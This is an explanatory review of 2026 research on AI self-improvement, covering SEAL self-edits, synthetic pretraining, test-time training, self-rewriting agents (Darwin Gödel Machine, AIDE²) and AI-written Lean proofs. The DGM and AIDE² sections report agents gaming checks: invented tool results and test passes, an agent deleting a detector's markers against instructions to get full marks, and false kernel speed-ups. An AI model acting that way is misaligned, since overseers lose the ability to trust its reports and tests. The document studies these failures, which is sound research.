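The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 200 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with 974 questions. The researchers updated the model either on one passage at a time, starting afresh for each, or on all 200 together. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
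| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and untrained self-edits | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0 | 43.8 |

SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 on single passages is about seven questions, which could easily be chance. The lead is clearer with 200 passages, where even the untrained self-edits did slightly better than GPT-4.1's text. A model may learn more easily from text in its own style, and Singh and colleagues suspected the same about solutions.

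A small change to the instructions could achieve as much as the outer loop. The researchers tried five prompts on single passages:

| What the prompt asked for | Before outer-loop training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A list of implications | 39.7 | 47.0 |
| A long list | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| A very long list | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Several rewrites of the passage | 49.4 | 55.6 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3 | 48.7 |

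Adding the word "long" to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.3%, higher than the original prompt reached after two rounds of training. In the published example, training also made the self-edits much longer, so the model may have partly learned just to write more. Training still added 2.5 to 11.4 points with every prompt, and the best result came from combining training with a good human-written instruction.

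In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B also write the instruction and some training settings. In its first attempt, the model set the learning rate (the size of each weight change) so high that accuracy fell to 4.4%. Accuracy recovered to 45.1% when the model was given a record of good and bad earlier instructions, but this was still below the 50.3% that the human "rewrite" prompt achieved before any outer-loop training. Two human-written instructions were the best in that record from the start, and none of the model's replaced them at the top. The model's proposals soon became almost identical to one another.

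Four rounds of training also lowered the "rewrite" prompt's score to 40.7%, whereas two rounds had raised it in the MIT experiment. Cheong and colleagues used a different model and left the original passage out of the training text, so it is hard to tell what caused the decline.

### Eight selected puzzles

The second experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must produce the missing half of another pair. Here the model wrote its self-edit by filling in a few settings. It chose which of four kinds of altered examples to add, such as rotated grids, and whether to train on whole examples or only on their outputs. It also chose the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Existing tools then produced the altered examples.

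A small Llama model with a billion parameters was trained on 11 puzzles and tested on 8 new ones, with five self-edits for each new puzzle. After training, 29 of the 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before. Without any weight update, the model solved none of the puzzles.

Zweiger and colleagues selected all 19 puzzles because this model could solve them with the right settings. A human-designed configuration therefore scored 100%, and the 72.5% is weak evidence of how well the model would do on ARC as a whole. Because the same human-designed settings worked for every puzzle, the model may have learned one good configuration rather than how to adapt to each puzzle.

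### Forgetting and cost

In the single-passage test, each update started from a fresh copy of the model. When the MIT team applied self-edits one after another to the same model, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, ran a longer test with 100 passages in a row. They also trained a model to name up to ten of its 28 layers for each update, leaving the rest unchanged. The reward was

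accuracy on the new passage − λ × average loss of accuracy on earlier passages,

where λ sets how much forgetting counts. All the methods trained on the same implications, and the scores, in per cent, were:

| Method | Just after each update | Earlier passages, after all 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| SEAL's procedure | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| Model picks layers, no penalty for forgetting | 34.3 | 14.6 |
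| Model picks layers, with penalty | 35.4 | 20.5 |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8 | 20.1 |

Even with the penalty, the model could in the end answer fewer questions about the earlier passages than before it had read any of them. A fixed rule prevented forgetting almost as well as the model's own choices did. Those choices mainly helped the model learn the new passage.

Errors can also accumulate. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that an update can reinforce mistakes in self-written data, a risk related to the loss of quality from unfiltered self-generated text. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) studies a tighter loop, in which each update changes the text the model writes for the next update.

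Training SEAL also takes a lot of computation. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because a whole model has to be fine-tuned and then questioned. Each round on the passages needed 750 such tests, or about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. Every passage also needs questions with known answers, so the outer loop can't learn from ordinary documents.

Wang and colleagues tried a reward that doesn't use questions. It depends on how much an update raises the probability of the new text and how much it lowers the probability of earlier texts. Their model correctly answered 42.3% of questions about long documents, compared with 38.0% for the original model with the full document in its prompt. The difference is weak evidence because the test covered only 40 documents.

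### Turning a small library into a large one

SEAL builds on synthetic continued pretraining, which expands a small collection of documents into a much larger and more varied one, then continues training the model on it with ordinary next-token prediction. Zitong Yang, who developed the method with colleagues, describes it in a Stanford thesis, *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026).

The source was 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then wrote about how the items in each pair or triple were related. A text with 30 such items offers 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, which leaves plenty to write about without repetition. This produced 455 million tokens.

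Training on this text raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 39.5% to 56.2% on 4,609 multiple-choice questions, which the model answered without access to the books. Training on the original books alone made it slightly worse, and training on paraphrases helped much less. When allowed to look up passages, the model scored 60.4% without this training and 62.6% with it.

The new text can help without adding facts because it states connections that the originals leave implicit. A book may link Ann to Ben in one chapter and Ben to Cara in another, but never mention Ann and Cara together. In Yang's simplified theory, a model learns only the links that its training text spells out. If each new piece of text has probability a of spelling out a certain link, that link is still missing after t pieces with probability (1 − a)ᵗ. Averaging over many links gives

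accuracy ≈ p + C(1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ),

where p is the share of links that the originals state, C is the share that a reader could work out from them, and μₖ is the proportion of missing links with probability aₖ. However much text the model generates, accuracy cannot exceed p + C.

GPT-4 was much stronger than the model in training, so some of the gain might have come from GPT-4's own knowledge. Yang therefore repeated the experiment using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write the text. Accuracy was lower, but it rose with the amount of text at the same rate as it had with GPT-4, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on a stronger teacher. People still designed the prompts and mixed in general text to limit forgetting.

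The thesis also applies the idea to pretraining, without a stronger model. A model learned to write one document from a related one, then expanded its own training collection this way. With the same total compute, training on the expanded collection beat repeating the original documents. The gain was 43% of what 20 times as much distinct real text would have brought for a 3-billion-parameter model, and 58% for a 6-billion-parameter one.

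### Practising just before answering

Other methods have the model train on self-written data after it receives a question and before it answers. In *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (Kaya and Rui, 2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reads a maths problem, writes six practice problems with solutions, trains on them briefly and then answers. The weight changes are temporary.

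Without any preparation for this task, practice raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 43.6% to 46.6%. Kaya and Rui then taught the model to write more useful practice problems, using 1,000 problems with checkable answers. During this training, a second network gives each practice problem a weight s, and the reward for writing problem i is

−∂L/∂sᵢ,

where L is the updated model's error on the real question. The reward is positive if giving that practice problem more weight would have reduced the error. Accuracy rose to 59.0%, compared with 49.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning on maths. Practising on real problems from the MATH training set instead lowered it to 41.2%, so the match between practice and question seems to matter.

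Song, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models*, did not use the preparation or the answer key. When asked to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), their model wrote the exercise (9 − 4x) + (6x − 11). Training for 10 to 40 steps on five such exercises, with solutions the model also wrote, raised the average score on seven maths benchmarks by 5.8 to 7.2 points across six models.

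Nothing checked the solutions, so these gains probably come from eliciting abilities the models already had. Some starting scores were also oddly low, such as Qwen3-8B's average of 24.7%, well below the smaller Qwen3-4B's 36.6%. A few worked examples may have fixed a problem with how the larger model presented its answers.

Reinforcement learning can also happen at this stage. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) describes TTRL, which uses a majority vote as the reward, and TTT-Discover, which keeps training a model on a single open-ended problem.

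### What the model decided

SEAL gave its model autonomy over some of the means of learning, which engineers usually control. The model chose the wording of its training text in one experiment and the training settings in the other. People chose the passages, the questions, the reward and when learning took place. The model could not skip an unimportant passage or postpone an update that would overwrite something useful.

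SEAL also comes closer than most systems to the test for recursive self-improvement, because its outer loop makes the model better at learning. The trained model gained 14.3 points over the base model, while the untrained model gained 7.0 from the same passages. However, progress slowed after two rounds, and nothing suggests that learning the facts in a passage helps a model write better self-edits.

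Zweiger and colleagues propose letting the model write its own test questions while it can still see the passage, which would remove the need for ready-made ones. Some questions could be invalid, as happened with R-Zero, but here the answers could at least be checked against the passage.

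## Agents that rewrite their own program

Testing a single SEAL self-edit requires fine-tuning a whole model. An agent also includes an ordinary program around the language model, called a scaffold or harness, which takes less compute to change. This program writes the prompts, runs the tools, stores notes and controls how many attempts the model makes. Improving it can make an agent much more capable without changing the model's weights, and an agent that can write code can edit its own scaffold.

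Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Nobody can prove this for a realistic AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

### An archive of agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) started with one agent, which had a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the changes. Each of 80 iterations produced one new agent:

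1. A script picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at a programming benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

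The first agent's editing tool could only overwrite whole files, so the model had to write out the entire file again to change one line. One descendant added a command that replaces a single passage and returns an error if the passage is missing or occurs more than once. Many later agents built on that version. Others made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks for changes to existing Python projects, and Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages. They also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The percentages of tasks solved were:

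| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |

These Polyglot scores come from only 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%. It unsurprisingly scored lower there, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.

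Removing the archive did the most damage because one bad edit then handicapped every later agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents. However, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison) reports that a self-editing agent without this kind of open-ended search improved from 17% to 53% on a random subset of the same benchmark.

The program that the DGM developed on SWE-bench also raised other models' scores. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting program. The program it developed on Polyglot, with OpenAI's o3-mini attempting the tasks, raised the scores of two Claude models by only about one point each. Zhang and colleagues count this as generalization too, but such small differences could be chance.

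Since no weights changed, the gains came from making better use of abilities the models already had. Some of that use takes more computation, such as making several attempts at a task instead of one, and the benchmark score doesn't reflect this because it counts only solved tasks.

### Full marks without fixing the fault

In another experiment, the DGM had to fix a fault in its own behaviour. During long tasks, Claude sometimes invented results for a tool it had not run, including reports that tests had passed. The researchers scored each agent on how well it prevented this, using a detector that relied on markers in the agent's records of real tool use.

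One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers that the detector relied on, despite an instruction not to change them. The fault remained, but the detector could no longer find it. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Agents in its lineage had tried measures such as deleting invented tool results from the model's text.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that such cheating was more common when the code was visible. But hiding the code did not prevent cheating, because the agents could still edit the part of their own program that produced the detector's evidence.

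### AIDE²: eight days without supervision

In July 2026, the company Weco announced AIDE², in which one agent rewrites the code of another. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, give the full account. The inner agent improves a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. The outer agent tries to make the inner agent better at this:

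1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far.
2. The new version works on a set of AI research tasks, with a fixed amount of money for each. It can see a public score for every solution it tries.
3. It submits one solution per task, and a script scores the solution on hidden data.
4. The new version replaces the old one only if its average hidden score is higher.

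If x̂ₜ is the solution that agent a submits for task t, and there are T tasks, its grade is

g(a) = (1/T) Σ hidden score of x̂ₜ.

The budget prevents an agent from getting a better grade just by spending more. The hidden scores also mattered, because about a quarter of the graded rewrites that failed had beaten the best version so far on the public scores.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven succeeded. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by the research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over about two years. Two further runs produced only two and four successful rewrites.

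The starting agent had put its whole history into its prompts and always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent used short summaries instead, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a run, depending on the benchmark. This left money for more attempts. It also divided its work among five strategies, including cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. It usually chose between them with UCB1, a rule from 2002 that picks the strategy with the highest value of

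average score + √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of steps so far and n is how many of them used that strategy. Suppose that in 20 steps, cautious edits have averaged 0.70 over 12 steps and rewrites 0.50 over two. The values are about 1.41 and 2.23, so rewrites get another try despite their lower average.

One added rule was meant to avoid solutions that scored high by luck, but it never changed the agent's choice in the later tests. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which parts of the code produce the gains.

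### Tests on unseen tasks

The researchers then tried two of the improved agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run. The agents' numbers give the step at which each appeared:

| Agent | ALE-Bench (programming contests) | MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | FML-Bench (machine learning research) | WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 15.0 | 0.262 |
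| Agent 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 19.7 | 0.798 |
| Agent 85 (final) | 1790 | 0.722 | 19.9 | 0.793 |
| Engineers' agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 19.6 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly improved on the starting one, but its lead over the engineers' agent is less consistent. The two score nearly the same on FML-Bench, and the difference on MLE-Bench is about as large as the uncertainty. The lead on ALE-Bench is large, but the engineers' agent did no better there than the stripped-down starting agent, so it was a weak baseline on that benchmark.

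On weather forecasting, the least familiar task, both improved agents found nearly the same solution in all three attempts, while the other two agents found a comparable one at most once. The gain was partly in reliability, as with much reinforcement learning.

The new program also worked with other models. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash, the inner agent's usual model, scored 1858 with the final program and a larger budget, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting program. On MLE-Bench, however, the new program made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance. Some of the benefit of a better program may be that the agent uses fewer tokens. *SoL-Pi* (Han, 2026) describes an automated search that cut an agent's token use by 45% to 49% with comparable performance.

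### False speed-ups

Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether the agents had learned to produce misleading results. They asked the agents to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents could time a kernel only in isolation, but the researchers then used it to train a real model. They counted a speed-up as false if less than half of it remained during training or if the kernel crashed.

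The share of false speed-ups fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% for agent 47 and 32% for the final one. The engineers' agent was also at 39%, but with only 38 cases, the final agent's lead over it is about three kernels. The fall from 55% is more convincing, although nearly a third of cases is still a lot for an agent that people might leave unsupervised. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a summary of the July announcement, gives somewhat higher rates of 63% for the starting agent and 34% for the final one.

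During the main run, AIDE² also found a bug in the evaluation. In one task, the scoring script crashed on every test case if a solution failed any one of them. The final agent included a patch for this bug, and Srikanth and colleagues contrast the patch with exploiting the broken evaluation. But the patch could raise the agent's own grade, so it is weak evidence of honesty. It also shows that the agent's code could affect how the hidden tests ran, even though the agent could not see the scores.

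### Did the improved agents become better improvers?

As with trained models, higher task scores do not show whether a new improver is better than the old one at improving agents. To test this, researchers have to give both improvers the same starting agent and the same budget, then compare the gains. A larger gain from the new improver would show one step of recursion, but an accelerating process would require many such steps.

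The DGM offers some evidence of recursion. The best SWE-bench score was 50.0% when the evolving agents changed themselves and 39.0% when the starting agent wrote every change. The share of children that could still edit code was also higher when the agents changed themselves (51.3% compared with 32.5%). But that share was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, where the agents did change themselves, so self-modification alone does not explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, with similar results, but report no repeats for the comparison versions.

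They also assume that an agent with a higher coding score will be better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a mismatch between the two and proposes judging an agent by the scores of its descendants instead. *Hyperagents* (2026) measures the skill of improving agents more directly, by holding the improver fixed and having it produce agents for a new task, grading olympiad-level mathematics. The original DGM method gained about zero, even when it started from an agent that had evolved on other tasks. In a modified system, where agents could also edit the procedure for making new agents, the skill transferred.

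The main AIDE² run cannot settle the matter, because the outer agent was always the one Weco's engineers had built. The outer agent also used a different model, Claude Opus 4.7. Improvements to the inner agent therefore never made the outer agent better.

Srikanth and colleagues ran a separate "ignition test" that compared agent 47 with the engineers' agent in the outer role. Each had to improve another copy of agent 47, in three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for agent 47 and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. Agent 47 got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, so it may have been a more efficient improver. The researchers call the result inconclusive because three runs per agent are too few, but more would be too expensive. The main run had also ended at 0.778, so these tasks may have left little room for a better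 improver to show an advantage.

According to Noqta, Weco claims only Level 1 on its own scale of self-improvement. Level 1 requires a sustained series of gains that carry over to new tasks and beat a fair human baseline at a fixed cost. Weco does not claim Level 2, called Ignition, which requires the improved agent to be better at making improvements. The company said it was "not near an intelligence explosion" with this system.

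*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes another test for recursion. One model rewrites the instructions that another copy of it follows when proposing improvements, and the researchers judge each set of instructions by the agents it leads to. A separate check rejects any instruction to weaken the tests. Before this stage, the ordinary improvement loop had levelled off after one or two accepted changes. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) concludes that some systems have become better at producing updates in limited settings, but that nobody has established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

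### What people fixed in advance

Both systems ran without people approving individual changes, but within limits that people had set:

| | DGM | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Solve more benchmark tasks | Get a higher hidden grade at a fixed cost |
| Tasks and tests | Chosen by people | Chosen by people |
| Who rewrites the code | The evolving agents | An agent built by engineers |
| Rule for keeping a version | Fixed | Fixed |
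| Model weights | Frozen | Frozen |

The agents had a lot of freedom within these limits. Nobody told the DGM to write a better editing tool, or AIDE² to shorten its prompts. They had more autonomy in how they improved than SEAL, which chose only training text or a few settings. But the fixed parts determined which changes counted as improvements, and the hidden tests kept AIDE² from accepting many changes that only looked good. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026) write in *who evaluates the evaluator* that such loops eventually stop improving, at a level that depends on the quality of the system and of the measurement.

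Later systems give agents control over more of the process. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that *Hyperagents* lets agents revise how they produce new agents, but not every rule for evaluating or accepting them.

Schmidhuber's theoretical machine could change its own goal if it proved that the new goal was better by the standards of the old one. Neither the DGM nor AIDE² can do anything like this. The DGM agent that removed the markers found a way to get the high score that people had told it to pursue, so it did not adopt a new goal.

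## Mathematical proofs written by AI in 2026

One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got full marks for fixing a fault it had not fixed, because it could alter the evidence the detector relied on. A mathematical proof is much harder to fake, since every step has to follow from earlier ones and a program can check this without judging how convincing the argument looks.

### How Lean checks a proof

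Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. The answer to the minibus problem takes one line:

theorem five_buses : 4 * 12 < 50 ∧ 50 ≤ 5 * 12 := by decide

The part before ":=" states that four minibuses have too few seats and five have enough. The part after it tells Lean to prove this by calculation. Most theorems need long arguments, and Lean requires every step, including those that mathematicians would skip as obvious. The steps must lead back to the axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics) or to theorems that Lean has already checked, many of them in a shared library called Mathlib.

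Lean doesn't check whether a statement means what its author intended. For example, it would also accept 50 ≤ 6 * 12, but this doesn't show that the school needs six minibuses. Reviewers must also check which axioms a proof uses. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) stated a famous theorem in Lean using an extra axiom that makes every statement provable. This allowed him to leave out proofs, but a proof that relied on the axiom wouldn't show that its conclusion is true.

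If the statement and the axioms are right, the checker will almost never accept a wrong proof. This matters most when success is rare, because a checker that makes even a few mistakes can then accept as many wrong attempts as right ones, as happened with STaR's harder questions. If a checker accepts no unsound attempts, a model can fail thousands of times and the one proof it accepts will still be right.

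People are less reliable at checking proofs. In February 2026, OpenAI had a model attempt the ten problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI (2026) at first thought the model's answer to the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis.

### Formalizing known proofs

Formalization means rewriting a proof so that a computer can check it. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. A community project to formalize it began in 2024, and its members expected the work to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized the proof in 11 days in August 2026, writing 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion tokens in total.

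Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, chose Fermat's Last Theorem as the goal and occasionally told the agents what to do first, for example "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents chose about 29,500 intermediate theorems, wrote them in Lean and proved them.

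The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, credits to Peng and three others. Prove2Me maps how the theorems depend on one another, so an agent can pick a theorem that still needs a proof and search for results to build on. Much of the coordination therefore came from software that people designed.

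The agents also checked whether each other's statements were true before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case the first had only reasoned about. Lean would have rejected any proof of the lemma, but the agents could have wasted a lot of time looking for one. They were poor at predicting their own progress. A step they expected to take weeks took just over two hours, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part in another form.

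Prove2Me checks each theorem on the assumption that the theorems it depends on are true, so two theorems that relied on each other would both pass. To rule this out, the team rechecked the whole set outside the platform. Another program confirmed that the final statement matches the one in Mathlib.

The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard leads the community project on a five-year grant. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says we learn a great deal about formalization from the result but nothing about mathematics.

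Some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, are far longer than Wiles's 129-page proof. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Each one either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, according to the online mathematics magazine Plus. Scientific American puts the proof at some 15,000 pages, spread over hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors.

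One participant in a Lean community discussion (2024) proposed formalizing this proof as "a standard challenge for AI", because it is too long for people to formalize but needs less advanced mathematics than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Solving open problems

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about points a fixed distance apart. The problem was open, so the model had no known proof to follow. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people substantially improved on the result within weeks.

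On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. When OpenAI published ten earlier results, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems the model had failed to solve. Of the October results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of sign errors and repaired 14 others, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

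One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems like colouring a map, where every town gets one of many colours and each road has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies all the rules, you can find it easily by picking a colour for one town, following the rules from road to road, and trying another colour if they clash. But if even 1% of the rules have to fail, following one of those rules can make every colour after it wrong.

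The conjecture, now a theorem, is about distinguishing maps on which some colouring satisfies 99% of the rules from maps on which no colouring satisfies more than 1%. With enough colours, this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that many other optimization problems are therefore hard even to solve approximately. For example, the best fast method for splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard.

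Proofs in this area typically represent each colour by a long, redundant string of bits, called a code, so that a test can detect most invalid strings by reading only a few bits. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told her husband, Aaronson, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She described it as "not the long code, not the short code – some alien craziness", referring to two codes that specialists already knew. These were her first impressions, from the night after the release, but she was well placed to recognise a familiar construction.

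Human researchers were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September. Three days later, he and two doctoral students posted a proof of a weaker, related conjecture. Their proof also used a new code. Since the rumours came first, the model probably did not get its proof from their paper.

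In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns functions closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean proof has 17.4 million lines, as Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes. Three days after his post, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the famous conjecture P ≠ NP. It compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

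determinant = ad − bc, and permanent = ad + bc.

In a table with n rows, each quantity combines n! products, and only the signs differ. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant in about n³ steps. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ. The new theorem states that no method built from additions and multiplications can find the permanent in a number of steps that grows only like a fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound, which for some constant c can be written as

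exp(c·(ln n)^(4/3)) = n^(c·(ln n)^(1/3)).

The exponent on the right grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds n², n³ and every other fixed power. But the exponent grows very slowly. If c were 1, it would be 1.9 for n = 1,000 and 2.4 for n = 1,000,000. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 instead of 4/3, so it is slightly weaker.

The two proofs appear to use similar techniques. Both compress the calculation in a highly nontrivial way and finish with diagonalization, an old method that constructs something different from every item on a list. Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme for solving a closely related question. The models therefore found an approach that specialists had missed, although part of it was familiar.

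### AI ideas in a human-written paper

On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding minimum spanning trees. If several villages need electricity, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects them all. The new method takes time proportional to the size of the network and uses no random choices. The best earlier method without randomness was slower by a factor of at most 4 for any network that could exist in practice. The advance is therefore mainly theoretical, but the problem had been open for decades, and Moshkovitz had spent roughly two years on it.

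According to the paper, the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The human authors' role was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it. This roughly reverses the roles in the Fermat project, where people had found the proof and AI agents checked it.

### What people decided and what the models decided

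| Result | Who chose the problem | How people steered the work | Time or computing power | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | An Anthropic researcher | Occasional priorities | 11 days | Other agents, Lean and a separate recheck |
| Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI | Usually one prompt per problem | On average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Lean |
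| VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic and OpenAI | – | – | Lean |
| Minimum spanning trees | – | "Minimal" intervention | Astra's Ultra and Max effort settings | The three authors |

The entries for the Unique Games Conjecture describe the October release as a whole. OpenAI said that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The figure for average computing power comes from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. By contrast, OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns how fluids behave, took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

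A single prompt can still contain a lot of help. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell what hints the other prompts contained. Huxiu reports that AGMAI, an independent group of mathematicians that advises AI companies, has called for more openness about the process. Aaronson's post on VP ≠ VNP does not describe how either company prompted its model. Some public prompts show a person pushing the model, such as one Willison quotes from Anthropic's work on cryptography: "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

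These results are evidence against the view that language models only repeat solutions from their training data. The Unique Games Conjecture had no known proof before, and a specialist did not recognise the central construction in the AI-written one. Another October result showed that the answer to a question about quantum computing, posed by Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg in 2007, is yes, contrary to what most experts expected.

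The models may still have combined known methods in many cases. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's paper on the Riemann zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. When the October results appeared, almost nobody had understood any of the proofs, so judging their originality will take time. The proofs also don't settle whether reinforcement learning created the ability to write them or brought out one the models already had.

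The models had a great deal of autonomy in how they solved problems. Claude's agents set themselves thousands of intermediate goals, but all of these were steps toward proving a theorem that a person had chosen. OpenAI's model also worked on problems that the company gave it. When the Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", it was condemning a decision by OpenAI.

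Success in mathematics may also be weaker evidence of how well models handle tasks that have no perfect checker. For example, Lean accepted the proof in the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture, but Lean does not check how well a paper is written, and the model wrote this one badly. Moshkovitz found the text impossible to read without AI help. The paper scattered its main claims, cited irrelevant work and used earlier results without explaining why known obstacles did not apply.

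## How much of Anthropic's AI research Claude carries out

AI research has no checker as reliable as Lean is for mathematical proofs. A script can time a program or calculate a test score, but deciding whether an experiment is worth running requires judgment, and it may take months to learn whether that judgment was good. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much of this work its Claude models do, and outside researchers have examined some of the evidence.

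Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, divides the work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. The company believes Claude can now often work out the method itself but is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

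### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model. It has to speed this code up as much as it can, and the result must still pass the original tests of correctness. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

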